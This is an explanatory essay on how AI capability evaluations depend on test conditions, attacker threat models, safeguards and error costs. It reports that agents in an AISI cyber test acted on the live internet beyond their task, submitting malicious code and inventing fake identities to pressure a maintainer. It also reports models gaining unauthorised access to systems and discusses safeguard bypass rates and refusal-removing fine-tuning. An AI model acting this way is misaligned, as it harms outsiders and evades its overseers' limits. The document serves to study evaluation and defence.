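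Which version to test depends on the decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that, for the previous release, the company assessed overall risk on Mythos 5.1. That made sense for deciding what safeguards Fable 5.1 needed, because testing with Fable's safeguards in place would have hidden some of the capabilities those safeguards needed to block. But Mythos has safeguards too, so a Mythos result also applies only to a particular deployment. Someone who wants to know what a thief could do with the model's weights would need a test with all the safeguards removed.

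Safeguards can also mask capabilities that nobody meant to restrict. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) cites Anthropic's own results for the 5.1 models on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos. According to paddo, Anthropic's footnote attributes the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards, even though the tasks have nothing to do with cybersecurity. A company choosing a coding assistant should go by Fable's score, because Fable is the version it can buy. The higher score is the better guide for an organisation with access to Mythos.

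Outside testers faced a similar choice when the first pair of models came out in June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5's safeguards passed queries on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and some of the queries caught were harmless. Outsiders couldn't use Mythos 5 to measure the model with looser safeguards because it wasn't publicly available. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, each tester chose between a "pure" evaluation of Fable alone and a "practical" one that included refusals and the switches to Opus. Artificial Analysis saw a switch on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, and published blended scores.

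In an invented example, 8 of 100 tasks go to Opus, which solves 4 of them, and Fable solves 69 of the other 92. The blended score is 73%. Counting the 8 tasks as failures gives 69%, and leaving them out gives 75% (69 out of 92).

A user who accepts Opus's answers will see roughly the 73% performance if their work resembles the benchmark. It may not, because an index with many science questions could trigger the safeguards more often than ordinary work does. The 75% covers only the tasks that the safeguards let through, so it is not a measure of general capability. If most of the missing tasks are in science, it is weak evidence of the model's ability in science.

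The product around a model can also hinder its performance. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of trials in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on biological research problems. The teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to particular product surfaces and tool use, and not necessarily to the model's capability. A laboratory that must use the same product should include those problems in its assessment. Someone estimating what the model could do with better software should try to fix them and repeat the trial.

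### A worked example with four setups

The following numbers are invented. A model tries to find flaws in a large set of programs. It solves 31% of the tasks in the default app, and 48% with tools and a tuned prompt. With ten attempts on top of that, it solves 66% at least once. Finally, a team fine-tunes the model, removes its safeguards and keeps everything else, and the figure rises to 74%. At present, 80% of users stay with the default app and 20% use the tools and tuned prompt. The average is therefore

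0.8 × 31% + 0.2 × 48% = 34.4%.

Suppose that everyone agrees on 60% as the standard for "can find flaws".

| Conditions | Solved | Meets 60%? | A decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default app | 31% | No | Whether to give staff the app as it comes |
| Current mix of users | 34.4% | No | What to expect across everyone who now uses the model |
| Tools and tuned prompt | 48% | No | Whether to build a service that acts on a single answer |
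| The same, with ten attempts | 66% | Yes | Whether to build a service that can check each answer |
| The same, fine-tuned and without safeguards | 74% | Yes | Whether to publish the weights, if attackers could use the flaws |

The model "can" find flaws for the last two decisions and "can't" for the others, even though everyone agrees about the results and the standard. If the standard were 30%, the model would pass under all the conditions, and at 75% it would fail under all of them. The choice of conditions changes the verdict only when the standard lies between the weakest result and the strongest. An evaluator with little money could therefore start with the setups expected to give those two results and stop if both pass or both fail. This shortcut assumes that the setup expected to do best actually does, but extra effort sometimes makes results worse.

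The 34.4% is an average across users, and no individual user gets that result. Most get 31%, and the 20% who use tools get 48%. The average also weights every user equally, while an economist may want to weight by the amount of work. If the tool users do half of all the tasks, the average over tasks is 39.5%. Moving more people to the tools could not raise the average to 60%, because tool users reach only 48%. Reaching 60% by moving users from the default app straight to the setup with ten attempts would require moving about 73% of all users, or roughly nine in ten of those now on the default app.

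The 66% is useful only to people who can check the answers, and for everyone else the figure is still 48%. All ten attempts fail on about a third of the tasks. If the tasks were equally hard, ten independent attempts would have solved nearly all of them, so the tasks must vary a great deal in difficulty, and an eleventh attempt probably wouldn't help much.

The 74% is the right figure for deciding whether to publish the weights, because anyone who downloads them can fine-tune the model and remove its safeguards. It doesn't measure the effect of the safeguards alone, because the team fine-tuned the model and removed the safeguards at the same time. To measure that effect, the developer would have to test the original model with and without its safeguards, changing nothing else.

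### The international network's design principles

Government institutes that test AI start from much the same point. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, completed its first best-practice guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It tells evaluators to establish first why they are running a test, because the purpose affects every later choice, from the benchmark to the scoring. The guidance deals mainly with tests that software grades and leaves many of the special problems of AI agents to other documents.

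The guidance gives three principles for designing a test: comparability, external validity and cost control. For comparability, it treats scoring answers separately from generating them. Evaluators should always score different models the same way, or they will be comparing graders rather than models. How far they should standardise the prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn. If a bank has to use one fixed prompt for technical reasons, it should compare two models with that prompt. But if it will tune the prompt for whichever model it buys, a shared prompt that suits one model better gives that model an unfair advantage.

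External validity means that the results hold outside the test. The network advises evaluators to copy the conditions of real use as far as is practical. For a customer service product, those conditions include the format of the prompts, the style of interaction and the difficulty of the tasks. Copying them can make results harder to compare, as the bank's case shows, and can be expensive, so evaluators have to weigh the number of tasks and repeated trials against their budget. The network leaves open whether versions of a test that use less computing count as good practice.

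According to the guidance, evaluators need not aim for the upper bound of what a model can do, but they should elicit the capability to a level relevant to what they are measuring. Elicitation still matters when they want to know about typical use. If a test sent questions in a format that confused the model, while the real app used one that worked, the test would under-elicit even for a claim about default use. Fixing the format would make the test more realistic.

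The network applies the same reasoning to scores, suggesting average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. But the worst case depends on what could go wrong. It is the setup in which the model finds the most flaws if the danger is that criminals will use it, and the fewest if the danger is that a company will rely on it to find its own flaws. Evaluators who report only "the worst case" could therefore mean either the highest or the lowest result.

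### Objections and replies

Naming the decision and the actor before testing gives some protection against people choosing conditions to suit the conclusion they want. Otherwise, a company with four results could publish the one it likes and then think of a decision to match. An evaluator who names them first has committed to facts that others can check, such as the app's default settings and how many customers use tools. The network's guidance supports this with preregistration, in which researchers agree on their aims and methods before they collect any data. It also suggests keeping back 20% to 30% of the tasks for the final score, so that nobody can tune the setup on the tasks that count. A company can still choose an easy decision in the first place, and a customer then has to notice that the result is about somebody else's work.

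A single evaluation also usually has to serve many readers, and testing every combination of conditions is impractical. Six conditions with three levels each would require 729 setups. But a few well-chosen setups can inform several decisions, as four tests did for five decisions in the invented example. A reader of that example who expects half of all users to have tools soon can work out a new average without running another test. Results can be reused this way only for conditions close to the tested ones.

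A general score is a poor substitute for results under the reader's own conditions. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of capabilities. The index can still be useful for ranking models or tracking progress over time, but an employer who wants to fill a job needs a test like Hong's.

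A harder objection is that evaluators often don't know who the actor will be. A developer about to release a model can't list everyone who will use it or foresee the tools they will build. Evaluators can partly address this by testing for several plausible actors, from a casual user to a well-funded team, and checking whether the decision would be the same for all of them. The uncertainty matters only if the decision would differ, in which case the developer has to consider which mistake would be worse and may prefer a deliberately cautious estimate. After the release, records of actual use can replace some of the guesses. These records help less once the weights are public, because the developer can no longer withdraw the model or see how people run it. It is then safer to assume that the actor can change nearly every condition.

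A person's purpose only selects which facts about a model are relevant, and those facts hold whoever asks. This answers the most philosophical objection, that models don't really have capabilities if the answer always depends on somebody's purpose. Water's boiling point similarly depends on air pressure, so a cook in the mountains needs a different figure from a cook by the sea, but both figures are facts about water.

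*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across structured test conditions, not as the name of a benchmark or the outcome of one task. A single failure might come from an ambiguous question or an error in reading the answer, so it doesn't count as a weakness until similar failures turn up under similar conditions. The paper uses these patterns to decide what training data a model needs, which would be pointless if they weren't real features of the model. The objector has to give up the idea that one number, with no conditions attached, could sum up what a model can do.

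## Misuse risk and the resources of an attacker

A developer deciding whether to release or restrict a powerful model has to consider criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. Because it can't survey them, it writes a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, how, and with what resources. The threat model determines the test conditions. AISI's long hacking attempts cost $10 each on average. At that rate, an attacker with $200 could afford 20, and one with $1 million could afford 100,000 or could spend much of the money on fine-tuning the model.

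### From the attacker to the test conditions

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang argues that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated or state them inconsistently. Preregistering these assumptions would make the results easier to interpret and compare.

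Most of these attributes correspond to conditions an evaluator can set. Money limits the number of tokens and attempts and the amount of fine-tuning. Skill determines how good the scaffold should be. Knowledge of the field affects what the prompts can contain and whether the attacker would notice a wrong answer. Access to the model isn't one of the six attributes. Zhang writes mainly for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, but for other models access may matter more than any of the six.

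*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) includes the attacker's patience in the calculation. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. This one concerns novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who each spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. It uses three estimates: how the chance of success grows with the time spent, how long novices will keep trying, and how much time they need to get past the safeguards. Without safeguards, the first two estimates give

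chance that a novice succeeds = Σ w(t) × s(t),

where w(t) is the share of novices who stop after time t, and s(t) is the chance of success for someone who works that long.

Suppose 90% of novices give up after a month and have a 1% chance of success, while the other 10% continue for six months and have an 8% chance. The overall chance is 1.7%. Now suppose that novices can achieve nothing without the model and that getting past its safeguards takes a month. The 90% give up before they get any help, and the other 10% have five months left. If five months of work gives a 6% chance, the overall chance falls to 0.6%. In this invented case, the safeguards remove nearly two thirds of the risk even though every persistent attacker eventually gets past them.

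### A novice, a skilled group and a state

The table compares three attackers. The skilled group pays for an interface that lets its own software send requests to the model.

| | Novice with a chat product | Skilled group with a paid interface | State with downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can change | Wording, and how long to keep asking | Prompts, scaffold, tools, number of attempts | Nearly everything, including the weights |
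| Has to accept | Safeguards, usage limits, built-in tools | Safeguards, prices, the risk of losing its account | The quality of the original model |
| Matching test | Product as sold, with people of similar skill | Safeguards on, with a strong scaffold and skilled people trying to evade them | Safeguards removed, with fine-tuning and a large budget |

A result that holds for one of these attackers can be badly wrong for another. According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. This acknowledgment is not evidence that a novice could get the same help from the chat product.

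For the skilled group, the cost of getting past the safeguards is a useful measure. FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimated what an attacker would have to pay to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. The novice in the safety case could afford $300 but might not have the skill to get past the safeguards with it.

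With open weights, a novice doesn't need the skill to remove a model's refusals, because someone else can remove them and publish the altered model, as people have done with many open-weight models. The novice then has a model without safeguards, but still doesn't have a state's budget or expertise. A threat model for an open-weight release therefore has to include what attackers can get from one another.

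### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025. Developers of earlier open-weight models had often estimated possible harm by measuring how frequently the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argued in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this method overlooks determined attackers, who would modify the model. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released version of the larger model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the OpenAI team fine-tuned it, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

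The team imagined an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of further training on an existing one. The researchers acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's own most effective training methods. They trained the model to stop refusing, without reducing its general abilities, and then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

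They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed model whose weights OpenAI has not released. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, which in biology means that a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model. It scored below o3 on every cybersecurity test. Fine-tuning helped little there, partly because the original model had never refused those tasks. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too soon. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without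 hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company used these results in deciding whether to release the model. OpenAI asked whether attackers could fine-tune the model to the High level, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either domain. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings contributed to the decision to release, alongside other considerations.

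The study is a good match for a well-funded attacker in 2025, but the team didn't apply malicious fine-tuning to the comparison models, which makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. The team used simple scaffolds and fairly small training sets, so an attacker might get more out of the model than OpenAI did. Attackers also have years to improve on the team's work, because OpenAI can't take the weights back.

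### Open-weight models since gpt-oss

Open-weight models have become much better at attacking computer systems. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading ones performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI agent has to break into. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. The model matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, although neither completed AISI's hardest range. OpenAI tested gpt-oss on different simulated networks, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but models now do much better than failing every network without hints.

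Given these results, developers should also read tests of a closed model with its safeguards off as a rough forecast of what anyone will be able to download some months later. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both closed models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run. The institute notes that the results don't reflect public deployment, where the safeguards are on. If the gap between closed and open-weight models stays at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model could reach a similar level in the first half of 2027.

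### Repeated attempts against safeguards

An attacker who can use a model only through a hosted service has to get past the service's safeguards, but can try more than once. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security startup, gives the chance that safeguards fail within one attempt. In early December 2026, that chance for GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.4% when the attacker sought help with chemical weapons and 2.9% with biological weapons. If attempts are independent, the pass@k formula implies that an attacker making 50 of them would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once for chemical weapons and about a 77% chance for biological weapons.

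Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. Suppose one attacker in ten knows a technique that works 14% of the time, and the other nine have no chance. The average success rate is still 1.4% per attempt, but after 50 attempts each, only about 10% of the attackers have succeeded, rather than the 51% the formula gives. The formula overstates the chance of success for a randomly chosen attacker and greatly understates it for the one with the technique, who is almost certain to succeed.

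The average success rate per attempt is a poor guide to what a particular attacker will achieve. Gray Swan's public red-teaming competitions, in which people try to break models for prizes, offer some evidence. In one set of results, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8% of the attempts worked. If everyone had made that many attempts with the same chance each time, practically all of them would have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 did. This could be because people differed in skill, or because most gave up early, since ten attempts at 2.8% give only a 25% chance of at least one success.

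Wallace and colleagues faced a similar problem when they estimated how many tries gpt-oss would need on difficult hacking challenges. They used a formula that allows for related attempts:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α).

Attempts are independent when α is 1. When α is lower, each new attempt adds less because it resembles earlier ones. With a 1.4% chance of success per attempt, 50 independent attempts give a 51% chance of at least one success, but an α of 0.7 would reduce that to about 20%. An attacker who learns from each failure could have an α above 1, and an α of 1.2 would raise the chance to about 79%. Using the 51% as a forecast therefore requires some evidence about α.

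The service provider can also limit the number of attempts. If it closes an account after ten suspicious requests, an attacker with one account has about a 13% chance of succeeding, assuming the attempts are independent, so the threat model also depends on how hard it is to open new accounts. Attempts are similarly limited when hacking a live system. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of their professional-level challenges. They thought this might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code in private, but would probably deter someone who has to stay unnoticed on another organisation's network.

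An attacker may need more than one success to cause harm. If a project requires answers to 20 questions, and each attempt has a 1.4% chance of success, each answer takes about 71 attempts on average (1 ÷ 0.014) and the whole project takes about 1,400. A technique that works on every question would greatly reduce that number. Failures of safeguards therefore differ in severity as well as frequency. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed grading them by how much capability an attacker gains, how broadly the technique works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*).

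### The cost of realistic tests

Copying an attacker's conditions can put outsiders at risk. In July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. It switched off the developers' cyber filters and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a capable human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of the runs, agents took actions on the live internet that went beyond the task and targeted real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2.

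In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. A human maintainer caught and rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The test setup contributed to the agent's behavior, since faulty instructions in some runs led it to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going outside its limits, and AISI had not explicitly told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But an agent also behaved this way in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

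AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it was ready to resume most testing by October 1, after tightening internet access, adding monitoring during runs and reassessing the design of its tests. Internet access, previously the default in these tests, now has to be justified.

A test meant to run offline can still reach outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to such systems during tests. An evaluation partner had told the models that they had no internet access, but had connected them by mistake. The Australian government guide *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) warns organisations not to rely solely on prompts or a model's own safeguards to contain such tests.

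The new restrictions make the tests less like a real attack, but how much less depends on what an attacker would use the internet for. Blocking access to common tools and reference material makes little difference, because evaluators can download them in advance. An attacker could also deceive real people, which evaluators can't ethically do. A test could include simulated maintainers, but nobody knows how closely their reactions would match those of real ones. For attacks that depend on deceiving people, a score from a closed test may therefore be too low.

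Sometimes restricting access makes a test more realistic, though. In the gpt-oss tests, OpenAI let the model browse the web but blocked sites with published solutions to the hacking challenges. An attacker facing a new target would have no such solutions, so the restriction brought the test closer to a real attack. Evaluators should restrict access just as selectively and report what the model could reach.

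Tests on a range with simulated targets could also overstate how much a model would help an attacker against a real victim, if the model is more willing to attack when its reasoning treats the target as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the July test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It is hard to tell how much reasoning that the target is simulated changes the model's behaviour.

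### Do worst-case tests exaggerate the risk?

Some security researchers think the whole approach overstates the danger. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that assessing risk requires a capability score as well as estimates of how often attackers would use the capability and how much damage they would do. Attackers adopt a tool if it cuts their costs, lets them reach more victims, requires little expertise or helps them avoid detection. A model can do well on a benchmark without offering any of these advantages.

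Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal money or passwords. Language models can write fluent phishing emails cheaply, yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in reports in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. Another organisation's count fell suddenly that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service offering free internet domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that the difficulty of writing emails probably wasn't what limited criminals. Phishing also requires infrastructure and expertise that a language model doesn't supply. They acknowledge that criminals may instead have been slow to adopt the technology.

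A worst-case test measures what an attacker with particular resources could get from the model. Critics are right that people often misuse the results. A score obtained with a million-dollar budget and no safeguards shouldn't appear in a headline about what any teenager can do. Whether such attackers exist, and what else would stop them, are questions for a later step of the assessment. If an evaluator builds those obstacles into the test by using a weak scaffold or a small budget, nobody can separate their effect from the result when the obstacles change.

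The obstacles also change over time. The phishing figures date from when chatbots mainly produced text for people to use. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. GPT-6 Astra has since broken into a better defended one without human help. An agent that can carry out a whole attack makes up for some of the expertise a weak attacker lacks. These results don't establish how many criminals will use such agents, or how well the agents perform against defenders who respond.

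A low rate of past misuse is also poor evidence about rare disasters. An event with a 5% chance of happening each year has about a 60% chance of not happening in ten years. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers and government institutes now treat a major terrorist attack that uses AI as a credible concern. This concern reflects expert judgement about what could happen, since there is no record of such attacks from which to calculate a rate.

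Finally, "worst case" is usually too strong a term. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a successful test gives only a lower bound on what a system can do, so an attacker with a better scaffold might do more. The paper adds that success in one setting may not carry over to another, which supports the critics. A test can therefore understate what a model could do with better elicitation and also overstate what a real criminal will achieve with it. How cautious a developer should be depends on how serious the consequences of each error would be.

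### Capability and added risk

The critics' point about existing tools calls for a separate measurement. Capability is what an attacker can do with the model. Added risk, which many researchers call marginal risk, is how much more harm to expect than if the attacker had only the tools already available. One way to write it is

added harm = Σ nₐ × (qₐ − bₐ) × Lₐ,

where nₐ is the number of attempts by attackers of type a, qₐ is their chance of success with the model, bₐ is their chance without it, and Lₐ is the damage from one success. This version assumes that the model doesn't change the number of attempts. If it draws in new attackers, their attempts add harm too.

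With invented numbers, the three attackers might compare as follows.

| Attacker | Success without the model | Success with the model | Added (points) | Attempts a year | Extra successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% | 3% | 2 | 500 | 10 |
| Skilled group | 30% | 45% | 15 | 20 | 3 |
| State | 90% | 92% | 2 | 5 | 0.1 |

The state does best with the model but gains only two points, because it could do nearly as well without it. Novices also gain two points, and they account for most of the extra successes because there are so many of them. But if a skilled group does ten times as much damage per success as a novice, skilled groups add the most harm. A benchmark score doesn't show how well each kind of attacker would do without the model, how many attackers there are, or how much damage each success does.

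Researchers can estimate how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities with an uplift trial, which gives one group the model and another only existing tools. Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so the trial has to use harmless tasks that require similar skills. The result also depends on which volunteers take part, because experts may gain little where novices gain a lot, or the reverse if only experts can recognise a good answer.

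The baseline also has to fit the decision. For a developer about to release weights, it includes the open-weight models people can already download, which is why OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three of them. How much a release adds to that baseline then depends on its date. The same model that would have been a large advance in one month may add almost nothing two months later, after a competitor has released something similar.

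Measuring only the risk that each model adds over the last can make a dangerous trend look harmless. Suppose 20 successive releases each raise a novice's chance of success by two percentage points. Every developer can truthfully report a small added risk, while the chance climbs from 1% to 41%. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem and advise developers of open-weight models to consider absolute risk as well as the increase. A developer could do so by also comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year.

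## Error costs and deliberately cautious estimates

Even after evaluators test a model under a particular attacker's conditions, they will be unsure how well that attacker would do, because the test covers a limited number of tasks and a better scaffold might get more out of the model. For example, an evaluator might estimate that a skilled group could use a model to find 40% of the flaws in a set of programs, give or take 10 percentage points.

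The evaluator could report 40%, which is an unbiased estimate if the evaluator's method is not too high or too low on average. Or the evaluator could report a conservative estimate, say 53%, deliberately set higher because an underestimate would do more damage than an overestimate. A third option is for the evaluator to report the unbiased estimate along with its uncertainty, and for the developer to apply a cautious decision rule, adding safeguards even if there is only a small chance that the true figure is dangerously high.

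The developer may act the same way whether the caution is in the estimate or in the rule. But a company that wants to use the model to find its own flaws can use an estimate of 40% with a margin of error, while 53% alone would mislead it.

### The best single figure

Suppose the developer will scale its defences to a single figure, x, and the true value is T. If x is too low, each point of underestimate costs u in extra harm. If x is too high, each point of overestimate costs o in wasted spending and blocked customers. The expected cost is

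C(x) = u × E[max(T − x, 0)] + o × E[max(x − T, 0)],

where E is the average over everything the developer thinks T might be.

Now imagine raising x by a small step. This saves u per point if the truth lies above x and costs o per point if it lies below. With F(x) for the probability that the truth is at or below x, the step is worth taking as long as u × (1 − F(x)) is greater than o × F(x). The best figure is the one at which the two are equal:

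F(x) = u / (u + o).

The developer should use the u/(u + o) quantile of its belief, which is the value with that share of the probability below it. If an underestimate is nine times as bad as an overestimate of the same size, this is the 90% quantile. For a belief that follows a normal distribution with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, that is 40 + 1.28 × 10, or about 52.8. If both errors are equally bad, the best figure is the median, 40.

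The rule assumes that an error's cost is proportional to its size. If an estimate 20 points too low is much more than twice as bad as one 10 points too low, the developer should choose an estimate above 52.8.

### Deciding whether to act

Many decisions have only two options, such as whether to switch on a filter. Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, U the cost of doing nothing if it does, and O the cost of acting if it doesn't. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × U, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × O. The developer should therefore act when

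p > O / (U + O).

If U is nine times O, the developer should act once the probability that the model has the capability exceeds 10%, even though there is still a nearly 90% chance at that point that it doesn't.

This rule and the quantile rule always agree when they use the same cost ratio. Suppose the model counts as dangerous if the skilled group could find more than 50% of the flaws. Under the belief above, the chance of that is about 16%, so the developer should act, and the conservative figure of 52.8% is also above the threshold. If the threshold were 55%, the chance would be about 7%, so the developer should not act, and 52.8% would be below the threshold.

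The developer can also run more tests before deciding. With costs of 9 and 1, either choice has an expected cost of 0.9 when p is exactly 10%, so an instant and perfect test would be worth up to 0.9 times the cost of a false alarm. When p is 1%, the same test would be worth only 0.09, because the developer would almost certainly carry on as before. Testing is therefore most valuable when p is close to the point where the decision would change. Real tests take time and can be wrong, so they are worth less than these figures.

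### Why the cautious direction reverses

"Conservative", like "worst case", means nothing until someone says which error is worse. The examples below use invented cost ratios to show which figure each of three readers should take from the same belief about the model.

| Decision | Worse error | Quantile | Figure to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| How strong to make safeguards against criminals | Too low, by 9 to 1 | 90% | 52.8% |
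| How to record the model's progress over time | Neither | 50% | 40% |
| How far to rely on the model to find a company's own flaws | Too high, by 9 to 1 | 10% | 27.2% |

A company that cuts its security staff because it reads "conservatively, 53%" is being reckless, because that figure is cautious for someone else's decision. The company should first correct for the differences between its own prompts and tools and the criminals', then allow for the consequences of error.

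A single safety plan can call for both high and low cautious estimates. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a plan to keep logs of all the company's critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and for concerning behaviour by people or AI systems. The cautious assumption is that Anthropic's models are very capable when it judges how much harm they could do, but that an AI monitor will miss a lot when it judges how many problems the monitor will catch. If the same model is both a the possible source of harm and the monitor, a cautious planner has to use a high figure for its capability in the first judgement and a low one in the second. The two figures are consistent as long as nobody presents either as the best estimate.

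### How caution compounds

A risk estimate usually combines several uncertain quantities, and analysts often choose a cautious value for each, which makes the combined estimate far more cautious than they intended. Suppose a total is the sum of three independent quantities, each with a bell-shaped distribution and the same standard deviation, s. Setting each quantity at its 95th percentile, 1.645s above its mean, puts the total 4.93s above its own mean. But the standard deviation of the total is only √3 × s, or 1.73s, because the three quantities are unlikely to be high together. The estimate is therefore 2.85 standard deviations above the mean, at about the 99.8th percentile.

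Under the quantile rule, the 95th percentile is right for someone who thinks an underestimate is 19 times as bad as an overestimate. The 99.8th percentile implies a ratio of roughly 450, which nobody intended. To put the total at its 95th percentile, the analyst should set each quantity at about its 83rd percentile. With ten quantities each at the 95th percentile, the chance that the true total exceeds the estimate is about one in ten million.

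Multiplying cautious estimates, as in the formula for added harm from misuse, also exaggerates the result. If each of three independent factors has a 95th percentile three times its median, multiplying the three 95th percentiles gives 27 times the product of the medians. But if the factors' logarithms are normally distributed, the 95th percentile of the product is about 6.7 times the product of the medians. The exaggeration is smaller when the factors tend to be high together, and it disappears if they always rise and fall together.

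Caution can also build up as a report passes from one person to another. An evaluator might report 52.8% without mentioning the margin it includes. A manager who takes this for a best guess with a standard deviation of 10 points might add another 12.8 points and arrive at 65.6%. Under the evaluator's original belief, there is only about a 0.5% chance that the true value is higher.

Extra caution is no substitute for correcting under-elicitation, although people sometimes use it as one. If a test with a crude scaffold gave 30%, and experience suggests that a good scaffold adds about 10 points, then 40% is the unbiased estimate for an attacker with a good scaffold. An evaluator who calls 40% conservative has corrected a known error but made no allowance for the remaining uncertainty.

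### Rudner, Jeffrey and Douglas on who should weigh the costs

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s over whether scientists should consider the consequences of error when deciding whether to accept a hypothesis. Richard Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that they can't avoid doing so. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wanted much stronger evidence to accept that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers now call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

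Richard Jeffrey (1956) replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should work out how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject it themselves. He considered the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. Someone vaccinating children needs to be surer of this than someone vaccinating animals, so a scientist who simply accepts the hypothesis can't serve both.

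Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has still accepted a hypothesis, that the probability is 90%. Jeffrey answered that being confident to some degree isn't the same as accepting a claim about one's confidence. That seems right, but it doesn't explain how the scientist arrived at the 90%.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Heather Douglas (2000) argued that the costs of error also bear on choices scientists make much earlier, when they pick a method, classify their data and interpret the results. One example comes from studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, in rats. Pathologists who examined the same liver slides at different times disagreed about how many showed cancer. A pathologist who is quick to call borderline slides cancerous will miss fewer tumours but raise more false alarms.

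Jeffrey's advice suits the last page of a capability report. A statement that the model "can find flaws" is useful to at most some readers. Giving a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10 lets each reader in the table above work out the right figure, without the evaluator needing to know what any of them stands to lose.

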